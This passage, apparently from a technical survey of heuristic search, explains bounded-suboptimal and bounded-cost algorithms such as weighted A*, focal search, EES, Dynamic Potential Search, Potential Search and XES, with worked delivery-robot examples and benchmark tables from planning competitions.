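| City navigation, few roads | 0.57 | 0.02 | Works badly |
| City navigation, many roads | 0.95 | 0.09 | Works well |

The sliding-tile puzzle gives the clearest comparison because both versions have the same states and moves. In the second version, moving tile n costs 1/n. The heuristic predicts the remaining cost almost as well as before, but a low-cost route may now consist of many moves of high-numbered tiles, so a low estimate no longer means that the goal is only a few moves away.

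In city navigation, the heuristic is the straight-line distance, but a traveller must leave each city through a single central point, so two places that are close on the map can be many actions apart. Adding roads makes routes more direct. The heuristic then predicts the remaining cost so well that greedy search works, even though the heuristic correlates poorly with the number of remaining actions.

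Wilt and Ruml tried their explanations on the same small set of domains, so the threshold between good and bad correlations is uncertain. The effect also occurs in planning. Thayer and Ruml report that weighted A* got worse at high weights in Zenotravel, a competition domain about air travel, when the aim was to minimize plan duration.

### What the plans actually cost

Holte and colleagues found almost no published data on how close weighted A* comes to its bound, so they ran the algorithm on tasks from the International Planning Competition. They used six admissible heuristics and weights of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per run. Their results cover 568 tasks from 42 domains.

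For five of the six heuristics, the median C/C* was 1.0 at every weight, so at least half of the plans were optimal even when the bound allowed a plan to cost 16 times as much as the cheapest. With these five, C/C* was below 1.15 on 75% of the tasks. The sixth heuristic, CEGAR, measures distances in a simplified version of the task. Its median rose slowly to 1.1 at w = 16, and its 75th percentile was 1.3.

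Costlier plans did occur, but they rarely came near the bound. Holte and colleagues counted how many of the 568 plans at each weight exceeded even the square root of w:

| w | Square root of w | Plans with C/C* above the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 73 |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 47 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 8 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 3 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 0 |

They also tested 100 sliding-tile puzzles, 200 pancake-sorting puzzles and 100 vehicle routing problems. In these three domains, more than three quarters of the plans were suboptimal at every weight from 2 upwards. But the worst plans were closer to optimal than the worst plans for the competition tasks. The sliding-tile results were somewhat worse than those for vehicle routing, and the pancake results were somewhat better.

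The competition results depend on which tasks Holte and colleagues could include. Calculating C/C* requires the optimal cost, so they began with 842 tasks for which it was known. They then kept only those that weighted A* solved with every combination of weight and heuristic, which removed about a third. Optimal planners can solve the remaining tasks, whereas people mostly use weighted A* on tasks that are too hard for optimal planners. On harder tasks, weighted A* may have more chances to make mistakes that raise the plan's cost. It solved all of the puzzles and routing problems, so the second filter removed none of them, and its plans for them were optimal much less often than its plans for the competition tasks.

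The after-the-fact bound closed much of the gap between w and the true ratio, C/C*. With every heuristic but one, it equaled C/C* on at least a quarter of the competition tasks when w was 2 or more, and it became more accurate as w grew. It was almost never exact on the puzzles and routing problems. A user can therefore often learn that a plan is much better than w guarantees, but only after the planner has found it.

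### What the bound permits and what the search does

A weight of 16 permits a plan that costs 16 times as much as the cheapest, but the search still favours low-cost plans, because its formula combines the cost of the path so far with a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. Raising w changes the balance between these two terms. It does not make the planner treat all plans within the bound as equally good, or accept a higher cost for any benefit other than a faster search.

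Designers of search algorithms take advantage of this. Thayer and Ruml's optimistic search looks for a plan with a weight of 2w − 1, which is higher than the user's bound allows, and then checks whether the plan is within w·C*. It usually is, and on difficult planning tasks with tight bounds this method often halved the search time. Some anytime planners start with a large weight and restart with smaller ones. Weighted A* uses one heuristic both to order the nodes and to guarantee the bound. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) explains that focal search separates these two functions.

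However, the tendency towards low-cost plans is not a guarantee. In the delivery robot example, plan A goes through the corridor and plan C goes through the courtyard. Suppose that plan E takes the parcel straight from the depot to the office in a single action with a cost of 40.

| w | Corridor | Courtyard | Office by plan E | Plan returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 40 | A, cost 10 |
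| 3 | 20 | 17 | 40 | C, cost 14 |
| 16 | 98 | 69 | 40 | E, cost 40 |

At w = 16, the search returns plan E after one expansion. The heuristic value at the office is 0, so the weight inflates the value of every node except the one that the expensive action reaches. The plan costs four times as much as the cheapest, and the bound allows a cost of up to 160. Holte and colleagues' counts suggest that such shortcuts are uncommon in competition tasks, at least those that optimal planners can solve. In a domain where one costly action can achieve the goal, a large weight makes the search more likely to choose that action.

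## Focal search and the separation of search from guarantee

Focal search uses an admissible heuristic only to limit which nodes it may expand, and any rule at all can choose among them.

Let f_min be the lowest f among the open nodes. The proof that A* is optimal rests on the fact that f_min never exceeds C*, which holds as long as the search reopens a state when it finds a cheaper path to it. Ruml calls this the key lemma. Focal search keeps a focal list of all open nodes with f(n) ≤ w·f_min and expands only nodes from that list. At a goal, f is the cost C of the plan, so any plan the search returns has

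C ≤ w·f_min ≤ w·C*.

The order in which the search expanded the nodes plays no part in this argument.

*Dynamic Potential Search* (Gilon, Felner and Stern, 2016) points out that weighted A* is a focal search. Suppose n has the lowest g + w·h and m has the lowest f. Then f(n) ≤ g(n) + w·h(n) ≤ g(m) + w·h(m) ≤ w·f(m) = w·f_min, so n is in the focal list.

*Probabilistic Focal Search* proves that focal search cannot return a plan until f_min reaches C*/w, because no plan costs less than C*. If w is 1.5 and C* is 30, f_min has to reach 20, even if the search finds a plan of cost 30 almost at once. So besides finding a plan, the search must raise f_min by expanding the nodes with the lowest f, as A* does, and these nodes are often far from the goal.

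### Ordering by steps to the goal

Judea Pearl and Jin Kim introduced focal search in 1982 with the algorithm A*-epsilon. To reach a goal in as few expansions as possible, it expands the node in the focal list with the lowest d(n), an estimate of the number of actions from n to a goal.

*Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information* (Thayer and Ruml, 2010) explains why this often goes wrong. Admissible heuristics usually underestimate, so f tends to rise along a path while d falls. The node with the lowest d is therefore often the one with the highest f in the focal list, and its successors' f values are too high for them to join the list. The search then switches to another path, where the same thing happens.

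The table shows an example open list of three nodes, with w = 1.5. The last column, f̂, is a more realistic prediction of plan cost, but A*-epsilon does not use it.

| Node | g | h | f | d | f̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 17 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| R | 11 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 18 |

Here f_min is 10 and the limit is 15, so all three nodes are in the focal list. A*-epsilon first expands R, which looks closest to the goal. Suppose R's only successor, R1, has g = 15 and h = 1. Its f of 16 is over the limit, so the search expands Q, whose successor also has an f of 16, and then P. If P's successor has an f of 13, f_min rises to 13 and the limit to 19.5. R1 now enters the focal list, and expanding it produces a plan of cost 18.

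Q was the only detour in this example, but a large search may have many nodes like it. Thayer and Ruml found that, on average across six test domains, A*-epsilon took 50 times as much computing time as their algorithm at a bound of 1.5 and 29 times as much at a bound of 2. At a bound of 5 it took 0.6 times as much, because a loose limit seldom excludes the successors.

### Explicit Estimation Search

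Thayer and Ruml's algorithm, Explicit Estimation Search (EES), uses f̂ to predict whether a path will stay within the bound. f̂ need not be admissible, and EES can learn it during the search. With a perfect heuristic, the lowest f among a node's successors would equal the node's own f, so any rise measures the heuristic's error over one action. If f rises by 0.5 per action on average and a node is about ten actions from the goal, EES adds 5 to the node's h.

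EES first picks out the open nodes whose f̂ is within a factor w of the lowest f̂. These are the nodes likely to lead to an acceptable plan. It then applies three rules in order:

1. Take the node with the lowest d among them, and expand it if its f̂ is at most w·f_min.
2. Otherwise, take the node with the lowest f̂, and expand it if its f̂ is at most w·f_min.
3. Otherwise, expand the node with the lowest f, which may raise f_min.

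The guarantee holds as long as f̂ is never below f. Any node that passes one of the tests then has f ≤ f̂ ≤ w·f_min, so it would also qualify for an ordinary focal list. Bad predictions can therefore slow the search without violating the bound.

On the open list above, EES considers R first, but R's f̂ of 18 is over the limit of 15. Q has the lowest f̂, but at 16 it is also over the limit, so EES expands P. The lowest f is now Q's 12, which raises the limit to 18, so R just qualifies. EES expands R and then R1, whose f̂ is also 18, and returns the plan of cost 18 after three expansions, compared with four for A*-epsilon.

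EES was the second or third fastest algorithm in each of Thayer and Ruml's six domains. Each of its rivals did badly in at least one domain, so EES had the best average at almost every bound. Weighted A*, for example, took between 2.4 and 4.1 times as long as EES on average at bounds from 1.5 to 5.

### Dynamic Potential Search

Gilon and colleagues took a rule designed for search under a fixed budget and replaced the budget with w·f_min, which rises during the search. Their algorithm, Dynamic Potential Search (DPS), expands the open node with the highest potential:

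u(n) = (w·f_min − g(n)) / h(n)

The numerator is the budget left after reaching n, so the potential is the factor by which the true remaining cost can exceed h before the plan goes over budget.

With the budget at 15, the potentials in the example are 1.63 for P, 1.5 for Q and 1.33 for R, so DPS expands P. The budget then rises to 18, which raises Q's potential to 2 and R's to 2.33. R now ranks above Q, although neither node's g or h has changed, so DPS expands R next.

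DPS therefore has to reorder its open list whenever f_min rises. Gilon and colleagues made this practical by grouping nodes with the same g and h, which always have the same potential. On the 15-puzzle with a bound of 1.1, the open list held up to 1.87 million nodes but at most 47 groups.

DPS does not need a separate focal list. A node is within the limit exactly when its potential is at least 1. The node with the lowest f has a potential of w + (w − 1)·g/h, which is at least 1, so the node with the highest potential must be within the limit too.

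DPS did best where all actions cost the same. One example is the pancake puzzle, in which a stack is sorted by repeatedly flipping its top part. With 101 pancakes and a bound of 1.11, on the puzzles that all three algorithms solved, DPS needed an average of 912 expansions, EES 26,688 and weighted A* 27,612. But DPS did much worse than EES on the sliding-tile puzzle in which moving tile n costs 1/n. DPS doesn't estimate how many actions remain, and that estimate matters most when costs vary widely.

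### Three queues in rotation

EES relies on uncertain predictions to decide when to raise f_min. Fickert, Gu and Ruml (2022), in *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search*, tried several ways of making this decision more carefully, but none improved performance significantly. One algorithm, DXES, ordered the focal list by the expected effort of finding an acceptable plan. It performed poorly, largely because it failed to raise f_min.

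Their successful algorithm, RR-d, keeps three queues and expands the front node of each in rotation. One queue puts nodes with low d first, to reach a goal quickly. Another puts nodes with low f̂ first, to make progress towards low-cost plans. Both contain only nodes with f ≤ w·f_min. The third contains all open nodes and puts those with low f first, to raise f_min. On the example's open list, a rotation in this order would expand R, then Q, then P.

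Fickert and colleagues compared the algorithms on 1,652 tasks from 48 planning domains, with w = 1.5. They used the LM-cut heuristic and allowed 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. In the table, RR-DXES uses the same rotation as RR-d but orders its focal queue by expected effort. The last two columns show geometric means over the tasks that all the algorithms solved.

| Algorithm | Tasks solved | Gripper, of 20 | Parking, of 40 | Expansions | Seconds |
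|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A* | 995 | 20 | 18 | 569 | 0.65 |
| EES | 967 | 15 | 18 | 558 | 0.91 |
| DPS | 1,012 | 20 | 20 | 472 | 0.55 |
| RR-d | 1,025 | 9 | 22 | 383 | 0.65 |
| DXES | 894 | 8 | 7 | 734 | 1.09 |
| RR-DXES | 1,052 | 18 | 23 | 371 | 0.65 |

RR-d solved only 3% more tasks than weighted A*, and EES solved fewer, partly because maintaining several queues takes time. RR-d also solved fewer than half of the Gripper tasks, while weighted A* solved all of them. The rotation raised the number of tasks DXES solved from 894 to 1,052. All three queues were useful, and versions that dropped either the f̂ queue or the f queue did worse.

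The ranking changes on puzzles and other standard search problems. The next table ranks four of the algorithms by average computing time over a range of bounds, counting only the problems that all the tested algorithms solved.

| Domain | Fastest to slowest |
|---|---|
| Sliding tiles, equal costs | RR-d, DPS, weighted A*, EES |
| Sliding tiles, cost equal to tile number | RR-d, EES, weighted A*, DPS |
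| Robot vacuum cleaning, equal or unequal costs | RR-d, EES, weighted A*, DPS |
| Pancakes, equal costs | DPS, weighted A*, RR-d, EES |
| Pancakes, unequal costs | RR-d, EES, weighted A*, DPS |
| Driving on a racetrack | RR-d, DPS, EES, weighted A* |

The ranking for pancakes with equal costs applies to the strongest heuristic. With a weaker one, EES was faster than RR-d, but DPS was still the fastest. DPS ranked last in both the tile and pancake puzzles when costs were unequal. RR-DXES solved the most planning tasks but was the slowest of six algorithms on average across these domains. A user who knows little about a new problem has some reason to start with RR-d, but these results do not show that it will be the best choice.

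### Raising the lower bound at random

*Probabilistic Focal Search*, from September 2026, uses an even simpler method. With probability p, the search expands the focal node that its usual rule prefers. Otherwise, it expands the open node with the lowest f. Both nodes are in the focal list, so the bound holds for every value of p.

The experiments compared this method with ordinary focal search at seven bounds from 1.05 to 2, with p = 0.7:

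| Domain | Solved by ordinary focal search | Solved with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle, three cost versions | 44.3% | 83.6% |
| Travelling salesman, 40 cities | 78.6% | 99.4% |
| Travelling salesman, 50 cities | 58.3% | 96.4% |
| Pancakes | 70.2% | 72.0% |

Two runs show why the gains differ so much. On a sliding-tile puzzle with unequal costs, ordinary focal search needed 444,774 expansions because f_min stayed the same for long periods, while the random version needed 43,972. On a puzzle with 101 pancakes, f_min was 98 from the start and w was 1.25, which gave a limit of 122.5. Both versions found a plan with a cost of 117, so f_min didn't need to rise. Ordinary focal search took 147 expansions, and the random version took the same 147 plus 30 unnecessary ones.

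The random version also needed more expansions when the bound was loose. With 50 cities and w = 2, both versions solved every problem, but the random one needed 26% more expansions on average.

### Searching from both ends

A bidirectional search runs forwards from the initial state and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. Shperberg, Morad and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics*, adapted an optimal algorithm of this kind, BAE*, to work with a bound w. Their version, WBAE*, is not a focal search, but it has to balance the same two tasks. In each direction, it expands the node with the lowest

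g(n) + w·h(n) + λ·e(n).

The last term uses an error, e(n), that can be measured during the search. When the forward search reaches n, it has found a path from the initial state with cost g(n). The backward heuristic estimates the distance from the initial state to n, and e(n) is the difference between this estimate and g(n). The user chooses λ, which can be at most w.

The search stops when it has a plan that costs no more than the average of the lowest values in the two directions. For BAE*, where w and λ are both 1, this average never exceeds C* if the heuristic is consistent. Shperberg and colleagues proved that a node's value in WBAE* is at most w times its value in BAE*, so the average in WBAE* never exceeds w·C*.

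A larger λ usually makes it easier to prove that a plan is good enough, but it also delays nodes with a high g, which the search needs to expand to complete a plan. The results on 100 sliding-tile puzzles show this trade-off, in average expansions:

| w | Weighted A* | Bidirectional, λ = 0 | WBAE*, λ = 1/w² | WBAE*, λ = w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 million | 4 million | 1 million | 1 million |
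| 1.2 | 3 million | 658,000 | 449,000 | 950,000 |
| 1.5 | 320,000 | 78,000 | 143,000 | 688,000 |
| 2 | 41,000 | 29,000 | 34,000 | 553,000 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 575,000 |

With a tight bound, most of the search effort goes into proving that the plan meets the bound, and the error term greatly reduces that effort. With a loose bound, a large λ makes the search more than a hundred times slower than weighted A*. Weighted A* also performed best on pancake puzzles with a very accurate heuristic. As in the tests of weighted A* on planning tasks, the plans were much better than the bound required, and even with w = 10 their average cost never exceeded 2.3 times C*.

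### Finding paths for many robots

Warehouses need collision-free paths for hundreds of robots. *EECBS* (Li, Ruml and Koenig, 2020) uses EES to find them. Each search node contains a path for every robot, but some of the paths may still collide. To expand a node, the search picks a collision and creates two successors, one for each of the two robots involved. In each successor, that robot gets a new path that avoids the place of the collision at that time.

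An earlier algorithm, ECBS, used focal search and preferred nodes with few remaining collisions. It had the same problem as A*-epsilon. As it removed collisions, the paths grew longer until they exceeded the limit, and the search then moved to a similar node and did the same. ECBS's lower bound on total cost rose by only about 0.6 in a search on a small grid. EECBS raised the bound by 5.2 on average when w was 1.04, and used 40% of its expansions to do so. When w was 1.2, it used almost none for this.

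Li and colleagues also added several techniques specific to path finding. In 2,000 runs on the small grid, the improved EECBS solved every problem that ECBS solved, and 444 more that ECBS could not solve within a minute. Its plans were no worse, with an average cost of 1,958 on the problems that both solved, compared with 1,967 for ECBS. On a large map, EECBS found paths for up to 1,000 robots within a minute and guaranteed that their total cost was at most 2% above optimal. The best optimal algorithms could handle at most 200 robots on the same map.

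Both algorithms also run a focal search to find each robot's path. The focal list contains partial paths that may lead to a route within a factor w of the shortest, and the search first extends those that collide least with other robots. A robot may take a somewhat longer route so that the group has fewer collisions to resolve.

### How the ordering rule affects the plan

Researchers have since used many other ordering rules. *RPT* (2026) plans routes for a robot looking for a target and orders them by the number of places left to visit, fewest first. *Scalable Algorithms with Provable Optimality Bounds for the Multiple Watchman Route Problem* (2026) tests two rules for a team of robots, one based on the sum of the robots' estimated remaining costs and the other on the largest, and both have the same guarantee.

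The choice of rule can change the plan considerably, even with the same bound and heuristic. In the delivery robot example with w = 5, the open list after the first expansion contains the corridor with f = 8, the courtyard with f = 9, and the office, which plan E reaches in one action of cost 40. The focal limit is 5 × 8 = 40, so plan E just qualifies. A*-epsilon returns it immediately because the office is zero actions from the goal. Weighted A* gives the courtyard a value of 5 + 5 × 4 = 25, expands it first, and returns plan C at a cost of 14.

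Both plans are within the bound of 50. Thayer and Ruml note that, unlike weighted A*, A*-epsilon and EES use only the estimated number of remaining actions once w is large enough. For a focal search to favor lower-cost plans, or plans with fewer collisions, its ordering rule has to include that preference.

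## Potential Search and plans under a fixed budget

Focal search has to keep raising f_min because its limit is a multiple of C*, which is unknown during the search. Bounded-cost search avoids this work because the user sets a fixed budget B, and the search looks for any plan that costs at most B, as quickly as possible. To check a plan, it only has to compare the sum of the action costs with B. It also discards every node with f(n) > B, because no plan through such a node can fit the budget if the heuristic is admissible.

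In *Potential Search*, Stern, Puzis and Felner (2011) defined the problem and gave the example of a customer who asks an online travel agency for a flight that arrives in time for a meeting. The cost of an itinerary is its arrival time. The customer can easily name the latest acceptable time, but could not convert it to a factor w without knowing the earliest possible arrival.

The budget serves as Simon's aspiration level, since the search accepts the first plan that meets it. The search can also use the budget to decide where to look next, before it has found any plan.

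### The chance of staying within the budget

Potential Search expands the node with the highest potential, which is the probability that a plan through the node fits the budget B. If h*(n) is the true remaining cost from node n, the potential is Pr(g(n) + h*(n) ≤ B). Nothing in a classical planning task is random, and *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) explains that the remaining cost is uncertain only because the search has not yet explored the relevant part of the graph.

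Calculating this probability would be difficult, but the search only needs to know which node has the highest. Stern and colleagues assume that h*(n) = X·h(n), where X is a random factor with the same distribution at every node. Then:

```
Pr(g(n) + h*(n) ≤ B) = Pr(X·h(n) ≤ B − g(n))
                     = Pr(X ≤ (B − g(n)) / h(n))
```

A larger value on the right of the last inequality leaves room for more values of X, so the search can rank nodes by

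u(n) = (B − g(n)) / h(n)

without knowing the distribution of X. Dynamic Potential Search uses the same ratio with a budget that rises during the search.

Suppose the budget B is 12, and the open list contains node J with g = 4 and h = 4, and node K with g = 8 and h = 3. J has a potential score of (12 − 4)/4 = 2, so a plan through J fits the budget even if the true remaining cost is twice the estimate. K scores (12 − 8)/3 = 4/3, so a plan through K fits only if the true remaining cost exceeds the estimate by no more than a third. Potential Search expands J, whereas greedy best-first search would expand K because its h is lower.

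A* would also choose J, but the two algorithms don't always choose the same node. In an example from Stern and colleagues, the budget is 120, one node has g = 100 and h = 3, and another has g = 10 and h = 90. A* expands the second, since its f is 100 and the first node's is 103. Potential Search expands the first, which scores 20/3, or about 6.7, against 110/90, or about 1.2, for the second. The path to the first node uses 100 of the budget, but a goal is probably close and 20 remains for reaching it.

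The ranking depends on the assumption about errors. If the heuristic were wrong by a random amount rather than a random factor, so that h*(n) = h(n) + X, the potential would be Pr(X ≤ B − f(n)). The node with the lowest f would then have the highest potential, and Potential Search would expand nodes in the same order as A*, whatever the budget. Stern and colleagues consider proportional errors more realistic. On a map, for example, a longer straight-line distance leaves room for more obstacles. They checked the assumption on the 15-puzzle by solving 50 puzzles optimally and comparing h with the true remaining cost at 2,507 states. The best-fitting line was h* = 1.34h − 2.47, which is close to a fixed multiple of h.

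They then compared Potential Search with a version of weighted A* that continues past its first plan until it finds one within the budget. The table gives average expansions on 75 puzzles:

| Budget | Potential Search | Weighted A*, w = 1.5 | Weighted A*, w = 2 | Weighted A*, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × C* | 258,883 | 124,218 | 553,348 | 1,261,070 |
| 1.3 × C* | 42,607 | 124,619 | 30,949 | 196,723 |
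| 1.5 × C* | 18,394 | 124,619 | 26,948 | 24,060 |
| 1.9 × C* | 10,559 | 124,619 | 26,948 | 10,996 |

With the right weight, weighted A* was faster than Potential Search at the two tighter budgets. But the right weight depends on the ratio of B to C*, which a user with only a budget does not know. With a fixed weight, a looser budget also stops helping once the first plan found is within the budget, which is why the column for w = 1.5 hardly changes. Potential Search has no weight to set, and it sped up with every increase in the budget.

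### Counting the effort that remains

Potential Search expands the node most likely to lead to an acceptable plan, even if finding that plan would take a long time. Thayer, Stern and colleagues (2012), in *Faster Bounded-Cost Search Using Inadmissible Estimates*, give the example of two nodes with potentials of 0.9 and 0.89. Potential Search expands the first, even though it is ten actions from a goal and the second is only one.

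Bounded-Cost Explicit Estimation Search (BEES) adapts EES to a fixed budget B. It considers the open nodes whose predicted plan cost f̂ is at most B and expands the one with the fewest estimated actions left. If no node qualifies, it expands the node with the lowest f, as A* would.

Suppose J is four actions from a goal, K is one action from a goal, and that action costs 3. Suppose also that f̂ adds 0.3 to f for each remaining action. Then f̂ is 9.2 for J and 11.3 for K. Both are within the budget of 12, so BEES expands K, while Potential Search still ranks J ahead of K.

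In tests by Thayer and colleagues, Potential Search and BEES performed almost identically on the ordinary 15-puzzle, where a plan's cost equals its number of actions. On the version in which moving tile n costs 1/n, BEES was more than 10,000 times faster at many budgets. Part of the reason may be that Potential Search assumes h and h* are proportional, and they were not clearly proportional in this version. BEES also beat EES at every setting of w tested, since EES has to prove a relative bound that the user did not ask for.

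BEES also has a weakness in that it checks only whether f̂ ≤ B, not by how much. If K were three actions from a goal instead of one, its f̂ would be 11.9. BEES would still expand K before J, even though a slightly larger error than predicted would put the plan over budget.

*Bounded-Cost Search Using Estimates of Uncertainty* (Fickert, Gu and Ruml, 2021) combines the two considerations in Expected Effort Search (XES). XES expands the node with the lowest T(n)/p(n), where T(n) is the estimated effort to find a goal below n and p(n) is the probability that the resulting plan fits the budget. Dobson and Haslum had proposed this ratio in 2017. For T, XES uses the estimated number of remaining actions. For p, it uses a bell curve centred on f̂, with a standard deviation of half the difference between f̂ and f. If the heuristic is admissible, XES cuts off the part of the curve below f. TheVALUE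 of p is then the share of the remaining area that lies below the budget B.

For J, f̂ is 9.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so p is almost 1 and T/p is 4. For K, f̂ is 11.9 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so p is about 0.58 and T/p is about 5.2. XES therefore expands J.

A comparison of the two possible orders shows why the ratio is the right measure. If the search tries J first, it spends T(J), and if that fails it also spends T(K). J should therefore go first when

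```
T(J) + (1 − p(J))·T(K)  <  T(K) + (1 − p(K))·T(J)
           p(K)·T(J)    <  p(J)·T(K)
           T(J)/p(J)    <  T(K)/p(K)
```

Here, starting with J takes about 4 units of effort on average. Starting with K takes about 4.7 on average, because it takes 3 units and has a 42% chance of requiring another 4.

Simon had arrived at the same rule with Joseph Kadane in 1975. Geiger and Barnett's *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* describes Simon and Kadane's problem, in which treasure chests are buried at several sites and a digger wants to find one at the lowest expected cost. If the digger can remove layers of earth in any order, he should start with the layer that has the highest probability of revealing a treasure per unit of cost. This ratio is the inverse of T/p. If a promising layer lies under a poor one, however, choosing the best available layer at each step is no longer optimal.

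XES is meant to avoid this problem by estimating T and p for the whole region below a node. The proof that its order is best assumes that the search finishes one region before starting another, and that failure in one region does not affect the others. Real searches jump between regions that often overlap, so the proof justifies the rule only for a simplified search.

### Results on competition tasks

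The 2018 International Planning Competition had a track for planning within a budget. Fickert and colleagues ran the algorithms on its 180 tasks, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. All of them used the FF heuristic, which bases its estimate on a plan for a simplified task in which actions never make anything false. Greedy search discarded paths that had already exceeded the budget but otherwise ignored it.

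| Domain, 20 tasks each | Greedy | Potential Search | BEES | XES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caldera | 8 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Caldera, second version | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Data Network | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Nurikabe | 4 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Settlers | 4 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Snake | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Spider | 7 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Termes | 11 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| All tasks | 45 | 52 | 60 | 66 |

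XES solved the most tasks, but only 37% of them. Greedy search did best in Agricola, which is loosely based on a board game, and in one of the two versions of Caldera, a cybersecurity domain, but it led by only one or two tasks in each. It was also the fastest on the tasks that every algorithm solved, averaging 1.69 seconds compared with 1.91 for XES. When the first plan that greedy search finds is within the budget, the extra calculations are wasted.

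Fickert and colleagues also used 2,147 tasks from earlier competitions and set each budget to the cost of the best known plan. Greedy search solved 1,098 tasks, Potential Search 1,344, BEES 1,425 and XES 1,550. In the Philosophers domain, however, greedy search solved all 45 tasks and XES only 14. XES kept its overall advantage when they raised the budgets, up to twice the original amounts.

An earlier experiment, in Haslum's (2013) *Heuristics for Bounded-Cost Search*, had the opposite result. It used 392 tasks from the 2008 and 2011 competitions, with budgets just below the cost of the second-best plan that any competitor had found. Greedy search solved 190, BEES 151 and a variant of Potential Search 128. Unlike the other two, Haslum's greedy search gave priority to actions that appeared in the simplified plan, but it solved only about 15% fewer tasks with this turned off.

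Haslum suspected that the specialized algorithms relied on assumptions that planning heuristics do not satisfy. BEES needs cost predictions that are too high about as often as they are too low. He found that in all but one domain, the heuristic's estimates of plan length erred in one direction at least ten times as often as in the other. Fickert and colleagues corrected the heuristic's average error during the search and had all the algorithms prioritize promising actions in the same way, which may explain the different result. Their greedy search also ranked nodes by estimated cost, while Haslum's ranked them by the estimated number of actions, which usually leads to a plan faster.

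Haslum also tried to build the budget into the heuristic. When the simplified plan was over budget, his method looked for a lower-cost one, and if that was still over budget, it multiplied the node's estimate by ten. This raised the number of solved tasks from 190 to 200. He concluded that using a budget to guide a search, and not just to discard nodes, remained a challenge.

The competition supports his caution. Coles, Coles and colleagues (2019) report in *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* that most entrants were planners from other tracks, adapted to return only plans within the budget. The organizers counted the two versions of Caldera as one domain, which left 160 tasks. The winner, Stone Soup, solved 87 of them by combining several planners. XES solved fewer out of 180, but it used only one search method, and the separate experiments are not strictly comparable.

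### Budgets that are too low, exact or too high

Some budgets come from outside the planner, like the start time of a meeting or the amount of fuel in a tank. A user who already has a plan and wants a cheaper one can set the budget just below its cost. Benchmark tasks usually come without a budget, so researchers derive one from the costs of known plans. For a planning competition, Coles and colleagues gave each task two fairly tight budgets. They explain that a very tight budget would have duplicated the competition's optimal track without the proof of optimality, and a very loose one would have duplicated the track for finding any plan quickly.

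The delivery robot shows what happens across the whole range. Plan A goes through the corridor, plan C through the courtyard, and plan E straight to the office. The table shows the potential scores after Potential Search has expanded the depot:

| Budget | Corridor | Courtyard | Total expansions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1 | No plan |
| 9 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 3 | No plan |
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 2 | A, cost 10 |
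| 12 | 1.67 | 1.75 | 3 | A, cost 10 |
| 14 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2 | C, cost 14 |
| 50 | 8.00 | 11.25 | 1 | E, cost 40 |

A score below 1 means that f is over the budget, so with B = 7 the search discards both nodes and reports failure at once. With B = 9 it has to expand both before it can rule out a plan. In general, when the budget is below C*, any of these algorithms must exhaust the part of the search space where f(n) ≤ B. That part is small if the budget is far too low, but if the budget is only slightly too low, the search does about as much work as A* does to prove a plan optimal, which in Gripper could mean expanding millions of states.

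When the budget equals C*, only an optimal plan is acceptable, but the search does not have to prove that the plan is optimal. With B = 10, Potential Search returns plan A after two expansions, while A* needs a third to rule out a plan of cost 9. Coles and colleagues report that satisficing techniques generally did better than optimal ones in the budget track, even when the budget was exactly C*.

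Finding a plan within a fixed budget can be hard even without having to prove it optimal. On the 20 standard Gripper tasks, with budgets set to the cost of the best known plans, greedy search solved only 7, Potential Search 8 and XES 12. The plans that are easy to find use only one arm and exceed these budgets.

Thayer and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with robot vacuum cleaners and sliding tiles. The tasks were easy when the budget was far too low, hardest when it was close to C*, and easy again when it was generous. The budget limits the cost of the plan but not the computation, so Fickert and colleagues needed separate limits on time and memory. A user who lowers the budget to save money may have to wait much longer for an answer.

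As the budget grows, the cost already incurred matters less to Potential Search, and its order approaches that of greedy best-first search. BEES and XES approach a search that only tries to reach the goal in the fewest actions. With a budget of 50, Potential Search returns plan E immediately because the office has h = 0 and so the highest possible potential. Plan A would have left 40 of the budget unused, but the search gives it no preference for that.

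## LAMA's first plans and their distance from the cheapest

A planner with no budget or factor to respect can return the first plan it finds. LAMA, the satisficing planner compared with Scorpion earlier, first runs a greedy best-first search to find any plan, then spends the rest of its time looking for cheaper ones. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, describe the version that won the satisficing track of the 2008 competition and measure how good its first plans were.

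### How the first search finds a plan

LAMA guides its search with two heuristics. One comes from the planner FF and solves a relaxed task, in which actions never make anything false. In *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works*, Hoffmann (2005) calls the length of the shortest relaxed plan h+. It never exceeds the length of the shortest real plan, because every real plan also solves the relaxed task. Finding a shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so FF builds a relaxed plan in polynomial time that may be longer than necessary. Its estimate is therefore not admissible.

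Suppose the truck example from the start has only one truck. It starts at R and has to fetch a package from L and bring it to R. LAMA first works forwards and estimates how many actions it takes to make each fact true. The estimate is 1 for the action itself plus the sum of the estimates for its preconditions.

| Fact | Action that achieves it | Preconditions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at R | None, true at the start | None | 0 |
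| Package at L | None, true at the start | None | 0 |
| Truck at L | Drive from R to L | Truck at R | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Package in truck | Load at L | Truck at L, package at L | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Package at R | Unload at R | Package in truck, truck at R | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |

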